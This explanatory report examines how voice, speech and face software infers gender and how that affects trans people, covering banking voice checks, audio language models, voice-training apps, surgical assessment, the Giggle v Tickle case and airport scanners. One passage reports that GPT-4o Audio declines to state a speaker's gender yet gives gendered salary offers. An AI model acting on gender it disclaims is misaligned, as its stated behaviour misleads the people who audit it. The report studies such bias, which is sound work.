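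To find out which pairs of voices caused the errors, Netzorg and colleagues scored each of the three cues as 0 (low), 1 (medium) or 2 (high) and added up the differences between the two voices. Two voices are six points apart if one is low in all three cues and the other is high in all three, and two points apart if they differ only in pitch, one low and one high. The further apart two voices by the same teacher were, the more often the programs classified them as different people, and at the greatest distances they almost always did.

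People also found the task hard. Six crowd workers got 59% of 200 pairs right, and the teachers, judging one another's voices, got 63%. Random guessing would have scored 50%. The crowd workers consistently judged that voices more than three steps apart belonged to different people, even though the researchers had told them that all the recordings came from two speakers. The teachers did no better than chance on the most distant pairs.

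The programs scored about 78% at their default thresholds, but this doesn't show that they beat the listeners, because the researchers scored them on all possible pairs instead of the 200 balanced ones. If that means every pairing of the three teachers' recordings, about two-thirds of the pairs come from different speakers, and a program that always answered "different" would score about 67%.

### From voice teachers to ordinary callers

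This was a stress test. It shows that neither program can recognize speakers across all the voices they can produce, but it doesn't measure what share of trans customers a bank would reject. Most people can't produce 27 voices, and a caller trying to access an account has no reason to sound as different as possible from the enrolled recording. The test was easier than real life in one respect, because each teacher used a single microphone, whereas a bank compares calls made on different phones, sometimes years apart.

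To estimate the failure rate, a tester would have to record the same people before and after testosterone or voice training and score the recordings at the bank's own threshold. Results could differ between trans men and trans women, because a trans man can't return to his old pitch once testosterone has lowered it. A trans woman who has trained her voice may still be able to pass verification by using her old one, although she may hate having to.

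In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that a voice is a fixed imprint, like a fingerprint. US federal law lists a "voice print" as an example of "unique biometric data". Yang and colleagues argue that a high benchmark score shows only that software can tell speakers apart under the conditions of the benchmark. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, who popularized the term voiceprint, reported 99.65% correct identifications, but his test used a closed set of speakers and recordings made around the same time. Yang and colleagues recommend testing how systems handle changes in a speaker's voice, including those due to age, speaking style and physical state. A bank could ask its vendor for results on recordings made several years apart.

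### Thresholds that depend on gender

Speaker verification systems have long made more errors for women than for men. In a 2013 contest described by Toussaint Hutiri and Ding, all 12 entries did worse on women, with an error rate 49% higher on average. Developers have often responded by building separate models for men and women. Jain and Wang, of the US cable company Comcast, proposed one model with two thresholds.

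The target was a false acceptance rate of 1% for everyone. In the test, this required a threshold of 0.30 for men and 0.34 for women, because recordings of two different women tended to score as more similar than recordings of two different men. Using 0.34 for everyone would raise the false rejection rate for men from 1.3% to 2.3%. Separate thresholds would prevent about ten failed calls per thousand for men without letting more impostors into women's accounts. These figures are approximate because the test included only 25 men and 15 women.

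The system needs the caller's gender to pick the threshold. Jain and Wang suggest taking it from customer records, as a bank could, or predicting it from the voice.

Suppose a trans man calls his bank and his voice scores 0.32 against his enrolled recording. If his record lists him as male, the threshold is 0.30 and the system accepts him. If it still lists him as female, the threshold is 0.34 and the system rejects the same call. A trans woman whom the system classifies as male gets the lower threshold, so she will be rejected less often, but more than 1% of impostors may get into her account, and she would have no way of knowing.

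Correcting the record doesn't always solve the problem. The thresholds depend on how similar the software rates the voices in each group, and Jain and Wang didn't report on trans speakers separately. A trans woman who hasn't changed her voice may score more like the men in the test. If so, a correct entry of "female" gives her a stricter threshold than she needs. Guessing gender from the voice can give inconsistent results. The teachers' recordings got nearly every possible prediction, so a caller whose voice varies could face different thresholds on different days.

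Using a threshold of 0.34 for everyone would avoid all of these problems, but men would have about one more failed call in every hundred.

### Telephone banking

A trans customer can fail a telephone banking check because of software or staff. The software compares the caller's voice with an earlier recording of the customer, while staff judge it by how they expect men and women to sound. Staff may refuse to help because the voice doesn't seem to fit the name or title on the account, even if the caller has answered every security question.

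Speaker verification software probably puts trans men at more risk than trans women, because testosterone changes their voices after they enroll. Trans women are probably more at risk from staff, since feminizing hormones don't raise pitch and listeners often hear their voices as masculine. Making a new recording would fix the software's mistake but wouldn't help a woman whom phone staff take for a fraudster. Staff need a rule that a voice that doesn't match the gender they expect is not evidence of fraud.

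The University of Bath's *Transgender consumers can face harm simply by trying to access everyday services* (2026) reports that trans people can experience discrimination and psychological harm when they use banks and other services. It recommends better staff training and systems that let customers update their names and pronouns without unnecessary evidence. These findings are about services in general and don't measure how often voice software or call-center staff turn trans callers away. Neither rate is known. A bank could estimate both by logging the software's score separately from the reason a staff member gave for refusing a caller.

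### Speech models that infer gender

Audio language models process speech directly instead of a transcript, so they can respond to how a person sounds as well as to what they say. Many can label a speaker's gender, although they are not marketed as gender classifiers. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on matched recordings of men and women and found accuracies from 36% for Llama-Omni to 99% for Google's Gemini Pro 2.5. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher, 2026) reported accuracies between 81.5% and 99.9% for three open models, before trying to remove this ability through training. The models could answer "X" if the gender was unclear, but the most accurate one never did.

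Both studies used recordings with only male and female labels, so they can't show how accurate the models are for trans people. Holtermann and colleagues also found that the models which detected gender best tended to show the strongest gender stereotypes, for instance when choosing between "lawyer" and "legal assistant" after hearing the same words in a man's or a woman's voice.

A model may refuse to state a speaker's gender and still act on it. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio consistently declined to identify speakers' gender when Holtermann and colleagues asked. In *The Model Hears You* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o to act as a hiring agent and offer men a salary of at least 80,000 and women at least 50,000, and its offers matched the speaker's gender 97.7% of the time. Buyers should therefore check how a system treats different voices, as well as how it answers questions about gender.

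The topic of a person's speech can also change the gender a model assigns to them. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) wrote passages on stereotypically masculine, feminine and neutral topics, with no words that gave away the speaker's gender. Synthetic male and female voices read them in three languages, and five models had to state the speaker's gender in one word. The table shows how often each model's answer differed from the gender of the voice.

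| Model | Topic fits voice | Neutral topic | Topic clashes, English | Topic clashes, Spanish | Topic clashes, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

GPT-4o Audio labeled a man's voice "female" every time the voice spoke in English about subjects such as nurseries. Across the three languages, each step toward a more feminine topic multiplied the model's odds of answering "female" by 22. For example, a voice it would label female 20% of the time on a neutral topic would get that label about 85% of the time on a feminine one.

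Liu and colleagues found that topic influenced all five models' judgments of gender when they pooled the languages. But their conclusion that every model judges gender by content and not voice goes too far, because Kimi-Audio followed the voice whenever the two conflicted in English or Spanish. The percentages for conflicting content and voice are also each based on about 20 recordings, and each language had only one male and one female voice.

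The study had no trans speakers, and its synthetic voices were clearly male or female. If a voice is ambiguous, the topic probably affects the model's label even more. A model might label a trans woman correctly when she talks about her children and misgender her when she talks about her job as a mechanic. Tests with trans volunteers should have each person speak on several topics.

To translate "I am tired" into Spanish, a speech translation system must choose *cansado* for a male speaker or *cansada* for a female one. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) reports that models choose the right form more often when they retain gender information from the voice, while some others lean strongly toward masculine forms. But the researchers caution against choosing the form from the voice, because that form may not match a trans speaker's gender.

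Some translation systems explicitly label speakers' gender. The live translation model in *Streaming Speaker Change Detection and Gender Classification for Transducer-Based Multi-Talker Speech Translation* (2025) does so with 98.9% accuracy, measured across individual words and punctuation marks from all speakers. A trans woman could hear herself misgendered throughout her speech with little effect on that figure.

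## Weighing the claimed benefits

Trans people use some voice and face software by choice, and developers, surgeons and researchers claim further benefits for it. Voice training has the best support, though trials have tested whether users like the software and can match its targets, not whether strangers hear the users' voices differently afterwards. The case for using gender classifiers to judge the results of surgery or look for discrimination is weaker, and in both cases researchers could ask the people concerned instead.

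### Voice training software

Voice training with a speech therapist in the US often costs more than $100 an hour and usually takes 15 to 25 visits, according to *TruVox Web-Based Software for Vocal Pitch Training in Transgender Women* (Weese, Wilkens and colleagues, 2025). That comes to at least $1,500 to $2,500 for hour-long visits, and insurance frequently doesn't cover it. Developers claim that software can guide practice between sessions, or serve as a basic substitute for people who can't get a therapist.

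Much of this software gives feedback on pitch. Vibrating vocal folds produce a sound wave that repeats at regular intervals. A typical program takes a short slice of the recording, measures how long the wave takes to repeat, and divides one second by that time to get the pitch. If the wave repeats every 5 milliseconds, the pitch is 200 Hz. The program does this many times a second and draws the results as a moving line.

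TruVox, a free web program from the University of Cincinnati for trans-feminine speakers, adds a second line for the target pitch, which is 200 Hz unless the user changes it. The target line changes color when the user's pitch is close enough. In one exercise, the user hums at the target pitch, chants a short phrase at the same pitch, and then says the phrase normally while the graph is blank. This is meant to carry the new pitch over from humming into speech. TruVox calculates pitch on the user's computer and sends no audio over the internet, which trans people had asked for in an earlier interview study.

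Weese and colleagues tested TruVox on 21 trans-feminine people in single supervised sessions. Participants gave it an average usability score of 79.8 out of 100, where 70 is a common pass mark for a first prototype. They did seven exercises ten times each, and in six of them came significantly closer to the target in the last five attempts than in the first five. People can evidently learn the exercises, but some of the improvement may come from getting better at steering a line on a screen. The study had no comparison group, 12 participants had already had professional training, and nobody checked whether participants' everyday voices changed. An earlier tester who used the program alone found one exercise stressful because she felt she was failing.

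In *Gender-Affirming Voice Training Delivered by a Novel Mobile App* (Alter, Kruglik and colleagues, 2026), 18 trans and non-binary people used a different free app, Attuned, for a week. Its video lessons, by a speech therapist and a throat specialist, cover resonance and intonation as well as pitch, and present each as a spectrum, without separate tracks for feminine and masculine voices. All 18 had a positive overall impression, though they may have been polite because their interviewers belonged to the team behind the app. Most hadn't noticed any change in their voices yet, and many missed having someone tell them whether they were doing the exercises correctly. Two of the paper's authors, not users, gave the app its usability score of 92.5 out of 100.

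### What trans users want from it

*How do I sound?* (University of Cincinnati, 2022) reports on a 57-question survey and 21 interviews with trans people about voice apps. Their priorities were feedback, personal targets, help with keeping up practice, and training in more than pitch. In *Beyond the "Industry Standard"*, Povinelli, Zhu and Zhao (2025) looked more closely at personal targets by interviewing six voice experts, nearly all speech therapists, and ten trans and non-binary people who had trained their voices for at least three months.

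The trainees described their goals in everyday terms. One man wanted a voice so masculine that coworkers who misgendered him would look silly. A non-binary trainee wanted people to take them for male most of the time and female occasionally. One expert's client wanted to sound like someone who could wear a ball gown and then get into a fight in a corner shop. A therapist has to translate these goals into pitch, resonance and other qualities the client can practice. The experts did this by having clients try out character voices, listen to examples and rate how comfortable each version felt.

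Existing apps tend to skip this step. Voice Tools, which most of the trainees had used, colors one range of pitches pink for female and another blue for male. Trainees and experts found such apps useful for tracking progress, but seven of the ten trainees and four of the six experts said that tying gender to pitch alone misleads people. Several also described people straining their voices by trying to reach a distant target at once. The experts preferred small steps and regular checks on whether the client still wanted the same voice, because goals change. One non-binary trainee no longer wanted the voice they had been working toward.

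Other training material can also push people toward a standard voice. One woman learned her vowels from YouTube videos and picked up a Californian accent, so people misjudged where she came from. The trainees and experts wanted a library of example voices searchable by age, culture and gender. They also suggested simulated conversations, because many trainees could produce the new voice while practicing but were afraid to use it in public.

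Voice changers, which alter a voice in real time, helped some trainees hear what they might achieve. One trainee was encouraged when people who heard the altered voice couldn't believe who was speaking. Another compared voice changers to photo filters and warned against fooling yourself. Povinelli and colleagues did not interview people who gave up within three months, so the study can't show what would have kept them going.

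### Two pitch trackers and one group of speakers

Pitch feedback also depends on the program that measures the pitch, and Wong (2026) shows in *TMASC* how much this can matter. The Transmasculine Attitudes and Speech Corpus holds questionnaires from 196 transmasculine people and recordings from 66 of them, gathered between July and October 2017. The speakers recorded a short fable on their own phones and computers, 50 in English and 16 in German. Wong measured their pitch with two free programs, Praat and REAPER.

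| Pitch of the group | Praat | REAPER |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 150.7 Hz | 119.1 Hz |
| Median | 137.8 Hz | 114 Hz |
| Lowest to highest | 88.2 to 489 Hz | 78 to 185 Hz |

(Wong calls the 114 Hz figure a mean but also gives 119.1 Hz as the mean, so 114 Hz is presumably the median.)

The two means differ by 31.6 Hz, or about four semitones. An average of 489 Hz is not believable for an adult reading aloud. Pitch trackers can make errors this large when noise is analyzed as speech, or when they measure half the true interval, which doubles the pitch. A few such errors would raise the mean but hardly affect the median. The medians still differ by 24 Hz, so the programs must also give different results for many ordinary recordings. Wong had no independent measurement to show which program was right.

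Suppose a trans man has a target of 120 Hz, and the two programs differ on his voice as much as they did on the group. With Praat's method, his app shows 151 Hz, just above the usual range for cis men, so he tries to lower his voice by another 31 Hz. With REAPER's method, the app shows 119 Hz, so he has already reached his target. If he changes apps during training, he may seem to suddenly lose or gain months of progress.

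A trans woman has the same problem in the other direction. A 32 Hz disagreement is wider than the 145 to 165 Hz range in which listeners begin to hear a voice as female. An inaccurate app would let her stop too early if it read too high, or make her strain for a pitch she had already reached if it read too low. TruVox's readings differed from Praat's by 15.4 Hz on average, mainly because Praat handled background noise better, so a noisy room could shift the result. Users are better off staying with one program and microphone in a quiet room and tracking changes in pitch instead of the absolute reading.

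The questionnaires also suggest that pitch alone doesn't determine how masculine speakers find their own voices. Speakers who called their voices "somewhat male" had a lower average pitch than those who called them "very male". Satisfaction was more closely related to pitch, and the most satisfied speakers clustered below 100 Hz. Wong surveyed each person only once, so the data can't show that lowering a speaker's voice makes them more satisfied.

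TMASC might also be useful for testing transcription on trans speakers, which is still missing. Its 50 English recordings exceed the 35 speakers per group needed to detect a ten-point gap in word error rate. A tester would also need cis speakers recorded in the same way, and would have to account for the text, *The North Wind and the Sun*, which is so common in speech research that software may predict words it can't clearly recognize from the audio.

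### Grading facial surgery

Chen and colleagues were the first to use gender classifiers to evaluate facial feminization surgery. They ran four publicly available neural networks on standardized front and side photographs of 20 trans women, taken before and after surgery on bone and soft tissue, and on photographs of cis men and women. On the frontal photographs of cis people, the networks correctly labeled 100% of the men and 98% of the women. The networks labeled the trans women female 53% of the time before surgery and 98% afterwards, and Chen and colleagues concluded from this that the surgery was effective.

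The percentages are consistent with 42 correct judgments out of 80 before surgery and 78 out of 80 afterwards, with four judgments per patient each time. But 80 judgments of 20 faces are much weaker evidence than judgments of 80 different women, because the networks probably make similar mistakes on the same face. The study also had no comparison group of trans women who waited as long without surgery, so hormones could explain part of the change.

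Chen and colleagues also report that the networks' average "confidence in femininity" rose from 0.27 to 0.87. This score probably uses a scale such as −1 to 1 rather than an ordinary probability. If 53% of the labels were "female" and each needed a probability of at least 0.5, the average would be at least 0.265 even if every other face scored zero, which makes an average of 0.27 very unlikely. The 0.27 should therefore not be read as a 27% chance that the networks would call a patient female.

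In *Sex classification of 3D skull images using deep neural networks*, Noel, Chun Fat and colleagues (2024) want to help surgeons plan operations as well as judge them. They trained three kinds of neural network on CT scans of 98 skulls, 50 male and 48 female by sex assigned at birth, and excluded anyone who had taken sex hormones. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a random female skull a higher "female" score than a random male one. An AUC of 0.9 means that the network ranks 90% of female-male pairs correctly.

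All three kinds of network exceeded an AUC of 0.9, but the results were unstable. The researchers tested on about 20 skulls in each of five rounds, and in the worst round even the best network sometimes fell below 0.8. They also warn that a fixed cut-off between "male" and "female" gave fairly low accuracy even when the AUC was above 0.9. A high AUC means that a network ranks many skulls well, which doesn't guarantee the dependable score a surgeon needs for one patient.

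To find out which parts of a skull matter, Noel and colleagues raised a small bump on its digital surface and ran the network again:

effect of an area = score of the altered skull − score of the original skull

If the "female" score rises from 0.40 to 0.46 (invented figures), the area has an effect of +0.06 and appears in red. Blue marks areas where a bump lowers the score, such as the brow ridge in several of the paper's examples. A surgeon could use the map to decide where to remove or add bone. But the study did not include patients before and after surgery, so it can't show that following the map would change how anyone sees a face.

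Both studies treat a typically female face as the goal. Chen and colleagues count an operation as successful when software labels the patient female as reliably as it does cis women. The skull map guides each patient toward the typical skull of people assigned female at birth. Human ratings can have the same bias. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons describes a study in which observers scored faces from one (most feminine) to five (most masculine). Trans women averaged 1.83 after surgery and cis women 1.25, and the researchers noted that the patients were still not equal to the cis women. By this standard, a patient who is delighted with her face can still fall short, and a non-binary patient who wants an ambiguous face would count as a failure.

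One argument for using gender classifiers to assess surgery is that many patients want strangers to see them as women, some for their safety. For these patients, a classifier's label roughly approximates a stranger's judgment and is easy to collect. Surgeons still rely on such labels. *Innovations in gender affirmation*, a paper on surgical guides for reshaping the jaw, cites improved recognition by AI systems as a benefit of surgery.

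Patients can state their own goals, though. *Assessing Preferences of Facial Appearance in Transgender and Gender Nonbinary Patients* describes a survey in which patients could choose any point between the most masculine and most feminine pictures of foreheads, hairlines and jaws. In *Quantifying Facial Feminization Surgery's Impact*, Alper, Almeida and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 trans women about their quality of life and their satisfaction with each part of the face. Cedars-Sinai, the hospital behind the skull study, plans to have the algorithm grade operations and to ask patients how satisfied they are. If the algorithm's grade and the patient's answer disagree, the patient's answer should count for more, because she has to live with the result.

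### Affirmation by software

Some trans men and women whom Foad Hamidi and colleagues interviewed said it would feel affirming for a machine to recognize their gender correctly. The evidence is stronger for recognition by people. Povinelli and colleagues cite earlier work on trans users of social virtual reality, where people meet as avatars and can alter their voices. When others recognized these users as the gender they presented, the users faced less harassment and felt better, and some took steps to transition offline.

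No study appears to have measured whether a label from software has the same effect. Several people in the Attuned trial had used apps that label a voice male, androgynous or female, but many doubted the apps' accuracy, which would make the labels mean less to them.

Wrong labels would also be common. The 2019 audit found an average error rate of 12.7% for trans women. At that rate, a woman who submitted ten photographs would have a 74% chance of at least one "male" label if errors fell at random. Errors probably cluster, so some women would see almost none while others would see "male" repeatedly. The women most anxious about their appearance may well be among those repeatedly mislabeled. At best, the chance of a pleasing label is a reason to let adults try such an app at home, but it doesn't justify classifying everyone who walks past a camera.

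### Voice assistants and synthetic voices

Some designers have tried to include trans people in voice technology by creating gender-neutral voices. The best known is Q, which the media company Vice and its offshoot Virtue announced in 2019 as the first non-binary voice for technology. In 2021, *Speaking from Experience* reported interviews with trans and non-binary users of assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and found that they needed much more than a new voice.

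According to VentureBeat's *Researchers find conventional voice AI overlooks trans and nonbinary users*, 13 of the 15 participants were negative about how well the assistants' voices represented them, and 11 said the assistants weren't designed for people like them. Participants objected to equating gender with a range of pitch. They feared that a single voice would ignore the differences among trans people, many of whom are simply men or women, and suggested a wide choice of voices with no gender attached.

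Participants also worried about the privacy and safety risks of ubiquitous devices and about the motives of the large companies that sell them. A smart speaker in a shared home, for example, might record someone talking about hormones when they haven't told their family. Some participants had mixed feelings even about features designed for trans people, because they doubted that developers would keep their promises. The researchers recommended involving trans people in the design from the start and, if commercial pressures prevent this, building assistants that are accountable to trans communities.

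A sample of fifteen people from LGBTQ+ groups in two cities can show what kinds of concern exist but not how common they are. The distrust seems to extend beyond this group, though. The Advocate's *Can queer people trust AI* reports a survey in which trans participants had more negative opinions of AI than cis participants.

For people who can't speak, the choice of synthetic voice matters more, because the device says their own words. On nearly every question in the survey *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), eight non-binary users of such devices rated their voices about one point lower on a five-point scale than 45 men and women did. Commercial libraries sort voices into male and female. Non-binary users described choosing one of the two, settling for a child's voice as the nearest thing to neutral, or using a mismatched voice on purpose. *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency* (Hope, Francis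 and colleagues, 2026) found that such users also wanted more control over how they express themselves through the device. Developers could provide a wider choice of voices and more control without software that guesses a user's gender.

### Finding discrimination

The strongest argument for inferring gender is that a company can't tell whether it treats men and women differently if it doesn't know people's gender. Many companies never ask, and old records or photographs may not indicate it. The study of computer science faculty described earlier inferred gender for this reason.

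Moderate accuracy may be enough to compare cis men with cis women. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the two groups are the same size, and a classifier mislabels 2% of each at random. The lender would measure approval rates of 59.8% and 50.2%, a gap of 9.6 points instead of 10, and so would still detect the disparity.

Comparing approval rates for men and women would not reveal discrimination against trans people. Suppose a lender has 5,000 male and 5,000 female applicants, 50 of the women are trans, and it approves 60% of everyone except the trans women, of whom it approves 30%. It approves 2,970 cis women and 15 trans women, or 59.7% of all the women. The gap between men and women is only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance, although trans women are half as likely to get a loan. Even perfect gender labels would not help, because the lender would have to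 know which applicants were trans, and software that could identify them would itself be a danger to them.

The lender could run a voluntary survey with one question about gender and another about whether the person is trans, and keep the answers from the staff who decide on loans. Some trans applicants would decline to answer, especially if they distrusted the lender, and those who had been treated worst might be the least willing.

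Small numbers also make differences harder to detect. *Gender-Based Heterogeneity in Youth Privacy-Protective Behavior for Smart Voice Assistants (2026)* surveyed young Canadians but left non-binary participants out of its main analysis because there were too few for its statistical model. Large differences can still appear in small groups, as they did among the eight non-binary device users. If individual ratings typically vary by one point, the uncertainty in a comparison of eight people with 45 is about 0.38 points. A one-point gap is 2.6 times that uncertainty and would stand out, while a half-point gap could easily be chance. A lender could combine several years of answers to find smaller gaps. Inferring gender from faces would give it more data on men and women but would not identify its trans customers.

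## Tracing the harms of automatic gender decisions

A gender label has no effect until someone sees it or acts on it. When the software's output leads to a closed account or a body search, it is usually through a rule that the operator wrote, and often a member of staff applies that rule, so the harm doesn't always start with the software. A harm counts here as documented if a court, an audit or a measurement has established it, as alleged if the evidence is the accounts of the people affected, and as predicted if it is inferred only from how a system works.

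Advertising is one of the areas where a gender label most directly affects how a person is treated. In *Gender is personal* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham describe a pizzeria in Norway where an advertising screen guessed whether the person in front of it was male or female, then offered women salad and men meat. People found out only when the software crashed and the screen displayed its code. Although the unequal treatment is documented, any harm to a trans customer is a prediction, and probably slight, since a trans man who saw a salad would think little of it.

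Automatic gender labels can do more harm when they control access to something a person needs. Keyes wrote in the magazine Logic that gender classifiers have also controlled entry to gendered facilities, and that it is difficult to know everywhere they are used. People may never learn that a hidden classifier turned them away, so there are probably more cases than have been published.

### Misgendering by people and by machines

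For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 trans people by telephone, for 36 to 91 minutes each, about software that automatically classifies gender. Eight participants described themselves as non-binary, genderqueer, bigender or gender non-conforming, and three worked in technology. The interviewers described uses in marketing, security and robots, avoiding examples that were plainly good or bad, and asked participants to imagine the software getting their gender right and getting it wrong.

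Every participant expected a wrong gender label from software to be unpleasant. Seven thought it would be worse than the same mistake by a person, three thought it would be about the same, and three thought it would be better. Some of the seven said that a machine, unlike a person, may give you no chance to correct it. Others feared that the label would feel more authoritative. One trans man said it would come from "a more precise mathematical analysis of me". Another participant pointed out that a whole team of developers would be behind the mistake instead of one stranger.

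Among those who saw no difference, one reasoned that a person is responsible either way because people design the software. Of the three who preferred the machine's mistake, two would attribute it to bad design, and the third thought a machine's error means less because there is no intention behind it. They seem to be divided over intention. In Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Facial recognition technology struggles to see past gender binary*, which covered the 2019 audit of face classifiers, a spokesman for the British LGBT+ group Stonewall said that being "deliberately misgendered" is deeply hurtful, but a classifier does not misgender anyone deliberately. Those who feared the machine's precision may also have overestimated its certainty. In that audit, one service chose a label for a young woman by a margin of about 0.00003.

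None of the 13 participants could name a use that would benefit the people classified, and all feared that operators would use the software to discriminate. One imagined a detector at a restroom door that guessed gender from the face, and another feared that a government would use the technology to keep trans people out of public jobs.

The participants were recruited through Facebook groups, personal contacts and fliers in community centers. Even in a random sample, seven out of 13 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from a quarter to four-fifths of trans people. The participants were also describing events they had imagined, and people often misjudge how they would feel.

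Research linking misgendering to distress has measured misgendering by people. Hamidi and colleagues cite the US National Transgender Discrimination Survey, in which 41% of respondents had attempted suicide, compared with 4.6% of the US population. Among respondents regularly misgendered at work, the figure was 56%. This correlation doesn't establish that misgendering led to the attempts. Colleagues who regularly misgender someone probably treat them badly in other ways too, and the percentages don't show whether the attempts came before or after the misgendering.

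It is hard to say how far this carries over to machines, because Hamidi and colleagues studied machines only through imagined scenarios. Misgendering at work is repeated and comes from people the victim has to deal with every day, neither of which is true of a screen in a pizzeria. An entry system that greets an employee with the wrong title every morning, in front of colleagues, would be much closer to misgendering at work. The 2019 audit documents that software misgenders trans people, but that this causes distress is a prediction, and a more plausible one for some systems than for others.

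### Refusal by a women-only service

A women-only service that screens applicants by selfie turns the label directly into a refusal. Suppose that 990 cis women and 10 trans women apply, and that the classifier makes the average errors from the 2019 audit, 1.7% for women and 12.7% for trans women:

cis women refused: 990 × 0.017 = 16.8

trans women refused: 10 × 0.127 = 1.3

The service turns away about 17 cis women and one trans woman, although each trans woman's risk is more than seven times as high. A manager who reads the complaints will conclude that the software mostly fails cis women, which is true of the total but not of the rates. A trans woman may also find it harder to appeal. A cis woman can settle the matter with any identity document, but a trans woman's document may say "male", or the service may not accept that she is a woman.

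Those refusals are predicted. In the best-documented case, Roxanne Tickle's exclusion from the Australian app Giggle for Girls, the software let the applicant in and a human reviewer removed her. The details come from the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026). Applicants uploaded a selfie, and another company's software judged whether the face was a man's or a woman's. Sall Grover, the founder, testified that the software was deliberately set below its maximum reliability, so that it would err toward admitting people. (With a typical classifier, an operator could do this by accepting anyone whose "female" score is above 0.3, say, instead of 0.5.)

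Tickle joined in February 2021 and read other users' posts for about seven months. In September or early October she found that she could no longer post or comment, and when she tried to buy premium features she got the message "User Blocked". She sent eight emails, and Grover replied to one, asking for her phone number. The only follow-up was a missed call. The court accepted that someone at Giggle, probably Grover, had removed Tickle during a general review of photographs that the software had accepted. Giggle removed a substantial number of users in such reviews.

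A review that covers only people the software has admitted can't help a trans woman, because it can add refusals but never reverse one. If the software admits nine of ten trans women and a reviewer then mistakes three of the nine for men, four of the ten are shut out instead of one. Reviewing the refused photographs instead would give the tenth woman a second chance. The law firm Sparke Helmore described the human in the loop as "part of the problem" in the title of its discussion of the case.

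The parties disagreed about what a woman is, but the court only had to decide what Australia's Sex Discrimination Act prohibits. Grover believes that sex at birth is the only valid basis for calling anyone a man or a woman, and the trial judge accepted that she believes this sincerely and without malice toward Tickle. She argued in her defense that the app was a "special measure", which the Act allows when its purpose is substantive equality between men and women. On this view, a space for women can't serve its purpose unless it can exclude everyone born male.

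Tickle had undergone surgery, and her Queensland birth certificate records her as female. She argued that Giggle admitted only women who were cis or who looked cis to a reviewer, and so treated her worse than a woman recorded as female at birth.

In August 2024 the trial judge awarded Tickle A$10,000 for indirect discrimination, which means imposing a condition on everyone that puts one group at a disadvantage. He rejected her claim of direct discrimination because Grover had not known that Tickle was trans. Grover had seen a photograph and thought it showed a man.

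Both sides appealed, and on May 15, 2026, three judges found that Grover and her company had discriminated directly against Tickle, first by excluding her and again by refusing to readmit her. They doubled the award to A$20,000, including A$8,000 for aggravating conduct. The Act's definition of gender identity includes a person's appearance, so it made no difference that Grover didn't know Tickle's history. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary, the judges did not need to decide whether the app was a measure for equality between men and women, because such a measure is not a defense to a claim about gender identity.

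The ruling on knowledge may matter well beyond this app. A classifier does not detect whether a face belongs to a trans person, and by the court's reasoning a company could not use this as an excuse for refusing someone. But the court was judging a person's decision, so it is still a prediction that the same reasoning would apply to a refusal by software.

Giggle argues in its fundraising appeal, *Reclaim sex based rights for women and girls*, that the judgment "effectively nullifies the protection of female-only spaces". *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (Law and Religion Australia, 2026), written by a legal critic of the ruling, makes the more technical argument that the special-measures section is a defense against every kind of discrimination claim. It notes that the judges admitted their own reading, which ties each defense to one kind of discrimination, was not the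 most natural one.

In *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), six judges of the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, refused permission for a further appeal on September 10, 2026, writing that there was "no reason to doubt" the lower court's interpretation. Nieuwoudt's *High Court Rejects Sall Grover's Final Appeal In Giggle v Tickle* (2026) quotes the campaign group Equality Australia calling this a major win, and reports that the Family First party was outraged that Grover could not take her case further.

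The ruling is narrower than either reaction suggests. Law and Religion Australia points out that a refusal of permission creates no binding precedent, and that the High Court said nothing about what "sex" means in the Act. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that "sex" in British equality law means biological sex. Grover also did not argue some of the Australian Act's exemptions, including one for services that by their nature can be provided only to members of one sex. Tickle's exclusion is a documented harm and was unlawful, but the courts haven't decided that every women-only service in Australia must admit trans women.

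### Alarms from body scanners

At airports, a wrong gender label can lead to a pat-down. Software in the body scanners at US checkpoints marks places where it detects something unusual under a traveler's clothes. For years, an officer first had to press a button for male or female, usually after a glance at the traveler, and the software compared the scan with a typical body of that sex.

If a trans woman has breasts and has not had genital surgery, the software may mark her groin when the officer presses "female" and her chest when the officer presses "male". Even an officer who tries to choose correctly may therefore set off an alarm, which usually leads to a pat-down of the marked area.

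For *Aviation Security* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, visited four airports and interviewed seven organizations, including a national trans group. Officials at all four airports and representatives of all seven organizations said that scanners or other screening practices could send some passengers, including trans people, for additional screening more often than others. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had collected no data that could show whether or how often this happened. GAO also held 12 discussion groups with TSA officers. Techdirt's *GAO Tells TSA It Needs To Make Sure Its Screening Tech Still* reports that officers said the machines frequently alarmed on trans passengers, people in religious headwear and people with certain hairstyles.

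GAO warns that these interviews don't represent every airport. Still, the officers who use the machines and the groups who criticize them gave the same account, and Security Magazine's *TSA aims to reduce false security alarm rate for transgender passengers* (2022) also reports that scanners based on two genders had caused false alarms. These accounts are good evidence that the problem was real, but they don't show how large it was.

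*The TSA Policy That Leaves Many Transgender Passengers Flagged For Extra Screening*, an article on the travel site Islands, describes people who expect a groin pat-down on every trip, and some who tell the officer that they are trans because the search then goes more smoothly. These are allegations, with no count of how often this happens. If they are typical, the alarm also harms travelers because they have to reveal their status to a stranger, possibly within earshot of a queue.

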